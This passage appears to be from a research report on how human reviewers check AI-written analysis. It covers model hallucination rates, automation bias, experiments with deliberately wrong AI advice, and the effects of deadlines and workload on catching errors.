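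Gemini 4 Carbon's published net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, was 54. Together with its 11% rate, this means that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and just under 5% incorrectly, so about 7% of its complete answers were wrong. If GPT-6.2 Astra answered 67% of the questions correctly, which would be close to the best scores in the benchmark, its 59% rate would mean that it answered about 19% incorrectly. More than a fifth of its complete answers would then be wrong, even though it would have answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon.

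A model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on an earlier version of the test, at 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Hallucination rates also change quickly. In September, the firm reported a fall from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59% in November, but the firm had changed the questions in October, so the increase doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse.

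The benchmark tests what a model can recall, so its rates don't directly apply to summaries of documents that an analyst supplies. They matter most when a draft includes facts that aren't in those documents. If the Tarn draft had also stated, without a source, that Norvia's landing ships can each carry 300 soldiers, the reviewer would have good reason to check the number whichever model wrote it, and even more reason if that model often guesses.

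### How analysts read uncertainty

Even a well-calibrated probability is useful only if the reader understands it correctly. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, describes the design of a study on how analysts interpret the uncertainty that AI systems express. Dreslin and Baweja planned to interview analysts at four national laboratories, show them AI outputs that presented uncertainty in different ways and ask how they understood each one. The interviews had not started when the report appeared in July 2025, so it has no results of its own.

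Its review of earlier research does include some findings. In a 2025 study of intelligence analysis, Dhami and colleagues compared words for probability with visual displays. Analysts responded slightly more to differences in the words, but were inconsistent with every format. In another study, non-experts said they slowed down and thought more analytically when they saw how uncertain a model's predictions were. A third study tested an AI assistant for medical data. The assistant flagged cases on which experts were likely to disagree and gave arguments for each answer. Experts using it reviewed a larger share of the disputed cases.

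Dreslin and Baweja conclude that people benefit most when a system explains why it is uncertain. For the Tarn draft, "40%, mainly because we don't know whether this year's exercise has been announced" would be more useful than "40%", because the reader would know what to find out next. The interviews were meant to explore analysts' preferences, so even when finished they would not measure whether such wording improves decisions, which Dreslin and Baweja leave to a later controlled experiment.

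### When the reviewer lacks the expertise

A careful reviewer who knows nothing about navies could still mark the unsupported statements in the Tarn draft and compare past forecasts with what happened. With access to the tool and the reports, they could also repeat the question in three wordings.

Comparing explanations requires much more knowledge. Someone who has never studied a landing operation may not think of an annual exercise or know that a missing hospital ship matters. They could still fill in the table, but its precise percentages would make guesses look like analysis. Checking statistical work also requires knowledge. In the hospital study, a reviewer can object to a simple comparison of prices before and after the merger only if they know that it is misleading.

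A reviewer who lacks this knowledge can ask someone who has it a specific question, such as "What else would bring fourteen landing ships to Port Sel in September, and what would we expect to see if it were an attack?" A naval analyst can answer that in a few minutes, far less time than it would take to review the whole draft. An AI model can suggest explanations too, but somebody still has to judge which are realistic. If no expert is available before the deadline, the reviewer can remove the 85% and state in the draft that its conclusion depends on the build-up being unusual for September, and that nobody has checked whether it is.

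## Why reviewers accept errors they were meant to catch

Reviewers sometimes accept errors that they have the time and knowledge to catch. Psychologists studied this problem long before language models existed, in people who relied on automated systems in aviation, medicine and the military. Much of their explanation is that people pay less attention to a system that is usually right.

### Complacency and automation bias

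Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) gave the standard account in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier experiments. Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that both depend on how people divide their attention.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. For example, a reviewer who has checked 40 of a tool's figures without finding an error may stop opening the sources, even though 40 checks without an error can't rule out an error rate of 7%. The review found complacency mainly in people who were doing other tasks at the same time.

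Automation bias means following a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is accepting something wrong because the AI supplied it, such as an incorrect revenue figure. An omission error is missing a problem because the AI didn't flag it, such as when its summary leaves out a field report.

Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias. This is a problem for organisations that rely on an experienced supervisor to catch what a junior analyst misses.

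The review predates language models, and an autopilot or an alarm is very different from a ten-page draft. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds evidence of automation bias with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the design of the tool and whether people are held accountable for the result.

### Why errors in a draft are hard to notice

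Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones. In laboratory searches for weapons in X-rayed bags, people miss a larger share of the weapons when few bags contain one. Reviewers probably also miss a larger share of wrong claims when errors are rare, because their doubts are then less often justified. For example, if a reviewer doubts 70% of wrong claims and 10% of correct ones, most of those doubts will be unjustified when fewer than one claim in eight is wrong.

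| Wrong claims per 1,000 | Doubts about wrong claims | Doubts about correct claims | Share of doubts that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 50 | 88% |
| 50 | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| 10 | 7 | 99 | 7% |

With ten errors per 1,000 claims, the reviewer has to look into about 15 doubts to find one error. Someone who keeps finding nothing may start to dismiss their doubts, and then the catch rate falls too.

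A more accurate tool can be worth having even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. If the error rate falls from 5% to 1% and the catch rate drops from 70% to 40%, a reviewer who checks every claim in an 80-claim report will miss about 0.5 errors on average instead of 1.2, although they are twice as likely to miss any given error.

A draft also gives reviewers an answer before they have formed their own. People's estimates stay close to the first answer they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested whether showing AI advice later would help. Members of the public decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, participants either saw the advice immediately or decided first and saw it only if the AI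 disagreed.

People who had already decided on an answer followed the AI less often. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice, so their overall accuracy did not change significantly. One explanation is that people anchor on their own first answer just as they do on a machine's.

In another of the experiments, participants could choose whether to see the AI's verdict, and they followed it more often when they had asked for it, perhaps because they asked when they were unsure. If the same holds for analysts, one who puts a question to AI would be more inclined to accept the answer than a supervisor who receives it in a draft.

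In an earlier study that Kokje and colleagues describe, participants followed an AI more often when the researchers told them it was highly accurate, even though its actual accuracy did not change. A vendor's claim of high accuracy could therefore lead reviewers to check less, even if the claim is false.

Reviewers can also miss errors because the analysis is well written. Readers have some reason to take clear prose as a sign of care, since a person who writes clearly about a company's debt has usually thought about it, but a language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make AI advice seem more credible. This is plausible, but testing it would require showing people the same wrong answer in fluent and clumsy versions.

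### Shaw and Nave's experiments with secretly wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people a chatbot without telling them that it would be wrong about half the time. Participants solved seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In an invented puzzle of the same type, a pen and a notebook cost $2.20 together, the notebook costs $2 more than the pen, and the task is to find the price of the pen. Many people would answer 20 cents, but then the two would cost $2.40. The correct answer is 10 cents.

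The chatbot ran on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, the software chose at random whether the chatbot would give the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation either way. Participants could consult the chatbot or ignore it, and they typed their own final answer.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory, with 121 people who had no chatbot and 238 who did.

| | Puzzles answered correctly |
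|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

A correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 14 (15 in the paper's abstract). These figures include the puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot, almost half of the total. *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (Wharton Executive Education, 2026), a summary from the researchers' own business school, presents the 25 points as the gain when people consulted the AI, but it is the average gain from having the AI available, whether or not people used it.

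The effect of consulting the chatbot was probably larger. People who asked it and got a wrong answer gave that answer 79.8% of the time, so they solved at most about 20% of those puzzles. Some may have asked because they were stuck, and these people would have done worse than average anyway.

People with the chatbot were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. An analyst's general confidence in AI-assisted work is therefore weak evidence that the work is right. In the third experiment, confidence in a particular answer was more informative, as people were more often right about the answers they felt surer of.

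In the second experiment, 485 people had the chatbot for every puzzle except one. About half also had a 30-second limit per puzzle. The limit reduced the share of correct answers from 46.9% to 32.6% on the puzzle without the chatbot, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the others. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer.

The third experiment tested whether rewards and immediate feedback would make people more careful. Of the 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. They also accepted its correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad.

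| | Wrong answers people followed after asking |
|---|---|
| First experiment | 79.8% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 74.6% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 72.3% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 80.0% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 57.7% |
| All the data combined | 73.2% |

People followed the wrong advice four times in five in the first experiment and nearly three times in four across all the data, so accounts that give different figures can both be right. The combined data, which include a small online repeat of the first experiment, cover 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at puzzles.

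The time limit clearly made people worse at solving puzzles, but the second experiment gives no clear evidence that it made them more willing to follow wrong advice. The combined analysis is less reassuring. Under the limit, people rejected a wrong answer and found the right one only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than without it. More of them rejected the chatbot's wrong answer but gave another wrong one.

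Pay and feedback helped, but people still accepted wrong answers. Those given both pay and feedback solved 64.2% of puzzles correctly without the chatbot, but only 45.5% when it was available and gave a wrong answer. The experiment also can't separate the effect of pay from the effect of feedback. If the improvement came mostly from feedback, it will be hard to reproduce at work, because an analyst who accepts a wrong figure rarely finds out seconds later and may never find out.

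### What the puzzles can show about professional analysis

The 80% figure probably overstates how much the chatbot misled people. The chatbot gave the tempting wrong answer, and people without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Many of those who gave the chatbot's answer would presumably have made the same mistake without it.

A stricter measure counts only the cases in which a person changes a right answer to match the machine's wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on automation bias in pathology, describes this measure, which comes from an earlier review by Goddard and colleagues. Shaw and Nave couldn't use it because they didn't collect people's answers before showing them the chatbot's. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better guide to the harm.

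People had reason to use the chatbot. If it was right on half of the puzzles, people who had it got about 51% right overall, compared with 46% for people without it. Assuming right answers still helped as much and wrong answers still hurt as much, a chatbot that was right only 40% of the time would also have helped slightly. Shaw and Nave accept that relying on a better system can be rational. But an average gain matters little to an intelligence agency if a minister acts on one of the wrong answers.

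The puzzles also differ from review in several ways, each of which could make professionals more careful than the participants were. Participants were looking for an answer, whereas a reviewer's job is to find fault with a finished draft. Participants also had no source document to open and no professional reputation to protect. The puzzles required no special knowledge, while a financial analyst may know at a glance that a profit margin is too high for a supermarket.

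Other differences could make professionals less careful. Anyone can check the price of the pen in a few seconds by adding two numbers, but checking a claim about a company's debt may take four minutes. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier work in which automation bias grew as advice became more complex to verify. People also have far fewer chances to become suspicious of a tool that is wrong 5% of the time than of a chatbot that is wrong half the time.

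The experiments therefore show that people often fail to make even an easy check when they are given a confident answer. They can't be used to estimate how often analysts catch errors, but they suggest that some people are better suited to checking AI answers than others. People who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often.

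### Military analysts with a language-model tool

In the experiment closest to intelligence work, reported in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 29 German soldiers 50 news articles that mentioned poison gas and Syria. The task was to brief a commander on the April 2017 attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and only about a third of the articles were directly useful for it. The experiment did not measure whether people caught the AI's errors.

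Fourteen of the soldiers used deepCOM, a tool that answered questions with references to the articles, summarised each article and highlighted names, places and dates. The other fifteen had an ordinary keyword search. Everyone had 25 minutes to answer 21 questions, citing a source for each answer, and then five minutes to judge how likely various statements were. Seven experienced military analysts did the same work without AI or a time limit, taking nearly four hours on average. The researchers used the analysts' answers as the standard.

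The soldiers with AI did better on 20 of the 21 questions, and their probability estimates were closer to the experts'. The benefit was clearest for short factual questions, such as who had controlled the town. On questions that needed an argument, the difference was too small to be sure of. Unlike the people solving puzzles, the soldiers with AI were no more confident than those without it.

Two were trick questions, with "none" as the correct answer. One was about which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed, and the other was about signs of an explosion without poison gas. The AI search got both wrong. Nitzl and colleagues don't report how many soldiers copied those answers.

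In the overall results, the AI group did worse on only one question, so it must have beaten the other group on at least one of the two traps. Perhaps some soldiers with AI opened the cited article and saw that it did not support the answer. Many soldiers without AI may also have got the question wrong or not reached it in time.

All 29 participants were master's students aged 20 to 33, so the experiment doesn't show how an experienced analyst would use such a tool. It does show that a tool can improve the average answer while getting some questions wrong. This is difficult for reviewers because when the rest of the work looks good, they have less reason to suspect the two bad answers.

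### Tests on doctors

The best evidence about experts comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's judgement with a known diagnosis. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 40 breast X-rays looked. Each came with a rating that supposedly came from AI, and 12 of these ratings were deliberately wrong. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, wrong suggestions had these effects:

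| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that expertise does not remove the problem.

AI may not be the main reason reviewers accept errors. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy whichever label it had. A confident draft from a colleague might therefore mislead a supervisor as easily as one from AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that Jabbour and colleagues also found that biased AI advice made doctors less accurate, even when the AI showed visual explanations.

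A newer trial seems to contradict these results. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compared pathologists' diagnoses with and without AI. Their accuracy got worse with AI in only 32 observations, or 0.6% of the total. Of those 32, 12 (0.2% of the total) met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

Those percentages are low partly because the AI was rarely wrong. It gave a wrong answer in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. If all 12 cases of harm were among those 120, as the definition implies, wrong answers did harm one time in ten. That rate is a better measure of how well reviewers resist errors, while the 0.2% is more useful for deciding whether to adopt the tool.

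One in ten is still much better than the radiologists' results. The pathologists may have been good at rejecting the AI's mistakes. Or the AI may have made its mistakes on difficult slides that the pathologists would also have misread, which don't count as harm because the AI did not change a correct diagnosis. The radiologists' AI could also be wrong about easy cases, because Dratsch and colleagues planted its errors.

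An AI-written draft probably contains both kinds of error. The reviewer might have made the same subtle misreading of an ambiguous report. A profit figure from the wrong year is closer to a planted error, since a reviewer working alone would probably have copied the right one.

### When people trust AI too little

A reviewer can reject many claims without catching errors. Suppose two reviewers each reject eight claims in an 80-claim draft that contains four errors. One rejects all four errors and four correct claims, while the other rejects eight correct claims and accepts all four errors. Both accept 90% of the draft, so an acceptance rate alone can't show whether someone relies on AI too much or too little.

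Doctors sometimes fail to get the full benefit of AI. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with their usual reference sources, although GPT-4 alone did well. In a second trial, on how to manage patients, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In 2026 Everett and colleagues found that doctors did better with AI whether they consulted it before or after forming their own view, but again did not clearly outperform the AI alone. *AI Consilium* summarises all three trials.

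The doctors may have relied on the AI too little, since a doctor who accepted all of its better answers should have done at least as well as the AI. They may also have asked it worse questions than the researchers did. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment gives more direct evidence of under-reliance, because participants overruled the AI too often when its confidence was high.

Financial analysts have been cautious about using AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the equity research industry* (Christ, Kim and Yip, 2025) surveyed 190 analysts from 140 firms that produce research for investors. About 58% used AI at least "a little", and average use was 1.77 on a scale from 1 (no use) to 5 (a great deal). Fewer than 3% used it mainly to make independent forecasts.

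Their most common concern was accuracy or bias, which 55% mentioned. Almost as many mentioned a lack of technical expertise or support. Some of the analysts Christ and colleagues interviewed had seen AI tools summarise information incorrectly, and wanted tools tested thoroughly before they used them.

Low use is different from under-reliance, because an analyst who never opens a chatbot hasn't rejected a correct answer from it. Avoiding an unreliable tool is also sensible. But avoiding AI can make analysis worse. Christ and colleagues cite a study which found that analysts who had been using ChatGPT made less accurate earnings forecasts during Italy's temporary ban on it in 2023.

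Adoption has probably grown since the survey, which Christ and colleagues first reported in 2024. In 2026 The TRADE's *Buy-side GenAI adoption hindered by broker research licensing restrictions despite 77% uptake* described a surge in asset managers' use of generative AI. Asset managers are customers for the surveyed analysts' research, so comparing the two figures can't show how much either group's use of AI has changed. Neither figure measures how often users accept AI's mistakes.

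## How deadlines change what reviewers accept

An analyst who is short of time may use AI more, accept more of its errors or produce worse work. These effects don't always occur together. Suppose an analyst working alone against the clock would get 70 of 100 questions right, and an AI tool gets 95 right. If the analyst copies all of the tool's answers, they use AI more and accept all five of its errors, but their score rises from 70 to 95. If the tool gets only 50 right, copying its answers would lower their score to 50.

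Pfaff's main concern about time pressure is that people will accept errors. To test this, an experiment has to give people wrong AI output and measure how often they accept it. Shaw and Nave did both, but their 30-second limit had no clear effect on how often people followed wrong advice.

### What researchers knew before 2025

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had members of the public choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. The screen showed each alien's symptoms and a set of rules, from which participants could work out the best medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

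In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a countdown and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien, and the others saw no timer. A second-best medicine earned half a point. "Flawed advice followed" is the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that people gave as their own answer.

| | Average score, no timer | Average score, timer | Flawed advice followed, no timer | Flawed advice followed, timer |
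|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| AI advice shown first | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first, then AI advice | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

When the advice came first, the timer made people follow flawed advice much more often, but their scores hardly changed. About 40% of the recommendations were flawed, so the increase amounts to roughly seven more flawed answers per 100 aliens. Half of the flawed recommendations still earned half a point, and people would have got some of those aliens wrong anyway. A manager looking only at scores would have missed the change. But the AI also helped people cope with the timer, which lowered scores by 15 points among people working without the AI.

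Under the timer, people who answered before seeing the advice followed flawed advice less often than those who saw the advice first, but they took 55 seconds per alien instead of 41. The extra time may be worth it for some people. In another group, which saw a mix of the two formats, the half who most often followed flawed advice scored about 70% on hard cases under the timer when they answered first, and 55% when the advice came first.

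In the other experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. When advice came first, they followed 51% of the flawed advice without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. One likely reason for the small gap is that people who had worked against the timer kept rushing after it disappeared. Analysts might also carry habits from an urgent job into the next one, but a 20-minute experiment can't show how long such habits last.

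Deadlines can also make people rely on AI less. Swaroop and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people first answered alone and then saw AI advice. Those with less time to reconsider usually relied on the advice less, which makes sense because changing one's mind takes time.

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) compared a time limit with the threat of losing money. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than chance. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. The AI misjudged half of the reviews.

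Participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer. In one round they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one, and in another they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus. Some saw only the AI's verdict. Others also saw the words that had influenced it, or an explanation written by ChatGPT.

The threat of losing money made people who saw the influential words more likely to switch to the AI's answer when the AI was right and they were wrong, but no more likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one. Among people who saw ChatGPT's explanations, it made both kinds of decision worse. People spent 40% longer on their first answer when they could lose money, but their overall accuracy barely changed.

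The time limit reduced accuracy. Under the limit, people who saw either kind of explanation also followed less of the good advice and more of the bad, but the statistical analysis did not confirm that the limit caused this. The limit was close to the roughly 30 seconds people spent on each review without one, but they still rushed, averaging 20 seconds.

More recent work suggests that stakes can make people more careful. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake were more willing to admit they did not know an answer and asked for AI advice much less often. When participants could not choose whether to see advice, stakes improved accuracy only for those who received it. An urgent intelligence assessment often combines high stakes with a short deadline, which may have opposite effects on how careful the analyst is.

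### Newer tests with wrong AI advice

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 members of the public pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds. Participants decided whether both photographs showed the same person, then saw a verdict from facial recognition software and gave a final answer. They knew that the software was right 92.3% of the time.

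People changed their answer in 17.7% of cases after a two-second look and in 14.8% after a ten-second look. They used the software more when they had less time, partly because their first answers were worse and so differed from the software's more often.

The experiment found no significant increase in accepted errors when people had less time, but each person saw only two software errors at each speed. On the pairs the software got wrong, seeing its verdict reduced accuracy by 44% after a two-second look and by 31% after a ten-second look. Hua and colleagues had predicted a larger reduction at the faster speed, but finding out whether the difference is real would require testing each person on more software errors.

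*Stuck on Suggestions* measured all three outcomes in 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a ten-second limit.

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to the AI's estimate (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
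| Correct judgements changed to match wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average error on all images with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Average error on all images without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |

A judgement counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a common type of DNA test. Under the time limit, the professionals gave the AI more weight, but it did not mislead them more often. When it did mislead them, their estimates were further from the truth than without the limit. For an intelligence analyst, this would be like changing a correct "unlikely" to "almost certain" rather than "likely".

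The difference in error size may be due to chance, because each column has only 19 such cases. Some of the changes might also have happened without AI, because the professionals were judging each image for the second time and such estimates vary between attempts. No comparison group repeated the task without AI.

### Ten or thirty minutes to reach a decision

Analysts usually have to weigh several documents that disagree. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people in the US a task of this kind. Each played a city council member deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. In return, the city would drop its lawsuits and give up future claims.

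Participants had to write an essay explaining their decision, using only the seven documents they were given. These included a leaked company estimate of the clean-up costs, a campaign group's pamphlet, a government brochure on the chemical and a largely irrelevant interview with the company's founder.

Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. In a pilot without a time limit, people had taken 20 minutes on average. Depending on their group, participants could use a chatbot for the first third of the time, the final third, all of it or none of it. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and had all seven documents.

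An essay earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on whether a source was trustworthy. It lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repeated argument. A language model scored the essays, and its scores agreed well with a researcher's on a sample of 100 participants. Participants also had to summarise as many of the seven documents as they could from memory.

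| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 10 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

With ten minutes, people who had AI from the start wrote the best essays. They did clearly better than those who got it only at the end, but their lead over people without AI could be due to chance. With thirty minutes, the order reversed and people who started alone scored about a point higher, though no difference between individual groups was statistically significant. Across both time limits, the best time to have AI depended on how long people had, and this overall pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance.

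Those who started alone also gained more from the longer limit. They scored three to four points higher with thirty minutes than with ten, while those who started with AI scored only 0.7 to 1.2 points higher.

People who had AI from the start also knew less about the sources. With thirty minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout recalled about two documents, compared with three for people who never had it. They were also worse at judging whether a document was trustworthy, getting 34% right compared with 44%. An analyst with the same gaps would find it harder to answer a supervisor's questions about the evidence.

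The chatbot was useful at the end for people who had enough time. With thirty minutes, people who got it in the final third made about as many arguments as those without it, but their essays were less one-sided. Eight of the 48 had argued only against the offer before they got the chatbot, then added an average of about two arguments in favour that it had also mentioned. With ten minutes, 38% of the people who got the chatbot late made little or no use of it.

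Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups. Each person did the task only once, so they couldn't know how they would have done with the chatbot at another time. The questionnaire also asked fairly general questions about thinking, such as whether they examined the logic of an argument. So an analyst may sincerely believe that AI did not affect their thinking and be wrong.

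### Why starting with AI helps only when time is short

The simplest explanation for why AI helped under time pressure is that ten minutes is too short to read seven documents and write about them. A chatbot's summary gives people arguments they would not have had time to find. With thirty minutes, they could find more arguments themselves, but people who started with AI mostly didn't.

Zhi and colleagues counted the arguments in each essay that the chatbot had not supplied. People who started alone included about two more such arguments when they had thirty minutes than when they had ten. For people who started with AI, the increase was 0.3 or less. With thirty minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout opened an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for people without it.

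When people use AI seems to matter, as well as how much they use it. In the thirty-minute version, one group had the chatbot for the first ten minutes and another had it for the last ten, and both worked alone for the other twenty. The group that had it first wrote weaker essays on average, even though few people copied its text and many used it only to summarise documents or check details. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's first answers anchored people, so they explored fewer ideas afterwards.

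The experiment did not test this explanation directly, and differences in effort could also explain the result. Participants received a fixed payment, so someone who had a passable essay after ten minutes had little reason to keep reading. An analyst who has to defend an assessment would have more reason to continue.

The experiment also doesn't show whether deadlines make people accept more wrong output. In testing, the researchers never saw the chatbot misrepresent a document. Starting with AI may therefore have weakened the essays even though the chatbot's answers were accurate, because people missed arguments they could have found themselves. A supervisor who compared each sentence with its source would not notice the missing arguments.

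A reviewer who opens an AI-written draft before reading any sources is in a similar position to the participants who had the chatbot first. If there is time, it is probably better to read the main sources and form a view before opening the draft. With only ten minutes, starting with the draft may be better. However, the participants wrote their own essays, so it is uncertain whether this also holds for reviewing.

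### Measuring how much work people hand to AI

It is difficult to measure how much someone uses AI, because one request may replace a minute's work and another an afternoon's. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, compare what a person did with an estimate of what the same job would have taken without AI:

1. Software records the person's keystrokes, clicks and screen, and language models group the recording into steps, such as changing a page's layout.
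2. A language model identifies the steps in which AI helped and replaces each with the steps an average person would have taken without it.
3. The score is the share of steps that AI saved.

**Offloading score = (m − n) / m**

Here *n* is the number of steps the person took and *m* is the estimated number they would have taken without AI. Suppose a developer takes 100 steps, ten of them with AI, and each of those ten would have taken seven steps by hand. Without AI, the job would have taken 90 + 70 = 160 steps, so the score is 60/160, or about 0.38.

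Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance software developers, who built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. The average score was 0.45 with one hour and 0.31 with four, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Developers with one hour rejected AI output less often and reused it almost unchanged in 26% of their interactions, compared with 12% for those with four hours.

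Most of the simpler measures did not clearly separate the groups:

| | One hour | Four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with AI help | 17 | 18 |
| Share of code that came from AI | 15% | 5% |
| Self-reported mental load | 3.63 | 3.56 |

Counting the steps in which developers used AI doesn't show how much work they handed over, because a request to build a whole feature counts the same as a question about one command. The share of code that came from AI leaves out help with planning, which may leave no text in the finished program. That share was three times as high for developers with one hour, but it varied so much between developers that the difference could be due to chance. Mental load may have stayed the same because developers with one hour handed over more work but had to do the rest faster.

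The share of steps done with AI help did differ by a statistically significant amount, at 16% with a one-hour deadline and 10% with a four-hour deadline. A team that records how people work might therefore notice greater reliance on AI without estimating what they would have done by hand.

The study is weaker evidence about deadlines than it may seem. Padmakumar and colleagues chose time pressure because earlier research had led them to expect it to increase reliance on AI, then treated the higher score as a sign that their measure worked. If the score had not risen, they might have blamed the measure. The study also depends on a language model's guesses about how people work without AI, although human raters found more than 85% of a sample of these guesses plausible.

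The score does not count accepted errors, and a high score isn't necessarily bad. Developers with higher scores did only slightly worse, on average, when answering ten questions about how their own program worked. The link became much stronger when the researchers left out 11 people who had relied on AI a good deal and still understood their code, but leaving out exceptions makes almost any pattern look stronger. Five of the 11 had used AI for features they did not know how to build, so they may have been learning from it.

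### Professionals and real deadlines

The table shows what each study found about the effect of having less time.

| Study | Use of AI | Acceptance of wrong output | Quality of final work | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | Not measured separately | More when advice came first, in one of two experiments | Almost unchanged with AI | Public |
| Haduong and Smith | Not measured separately | No clear change | Worse | Public |
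| Hua and colleagues | More | No clear change, but few errors to accept | Slightly worse | Public |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | More | Equally often, perhaps with larger errors | Almost unchanged with AI | Pathology professionals |
| Zhi and colleagues | Not compared directly | Not measured | Worse, especially for people who started alone | Public |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | More | Not measured | Not reported | Freelance developers |

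Two of the studies tested professionals, but neither used a real deadline. The developers had a time limit set by the researchers, and the pathology professionals had a ten-second countdown. *Stuck on Suggestions* points out that in hospitals, time pressure usually comes from the number of cases.

None of the participants was an intelligence or financial analyst reviewing a finished AI-written draft. Analysts at work can also do things the experiments didn't allow, such as asking for another hour, cutting the claims they haven't checked or telling the reader which parts are unverified. Analysts who do any of these may let fewer errors through than the experiments suggest. Fear of missing the deadline may lead others to let more through.

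## How heavy workloads change the quality of judgement

A heavy workload might reduce coverage, because the analyst has less time for each draft and checks fewer claims. It might also reduce the catch rate, because a distracted or tired analyst notices fewer errors in the claims they do check.

### Evidence from before generative AI

In the 1990s, psychologists had volunteers steer an aircraft and manage its fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while software watched the engine gauges. The volunteers also had to step in when the software missed a fault. They overlooked many of these faults when they had all three jobs to do, while volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught most of them. This is why Parasuraman and Manzey linked complacency to competing tasks.

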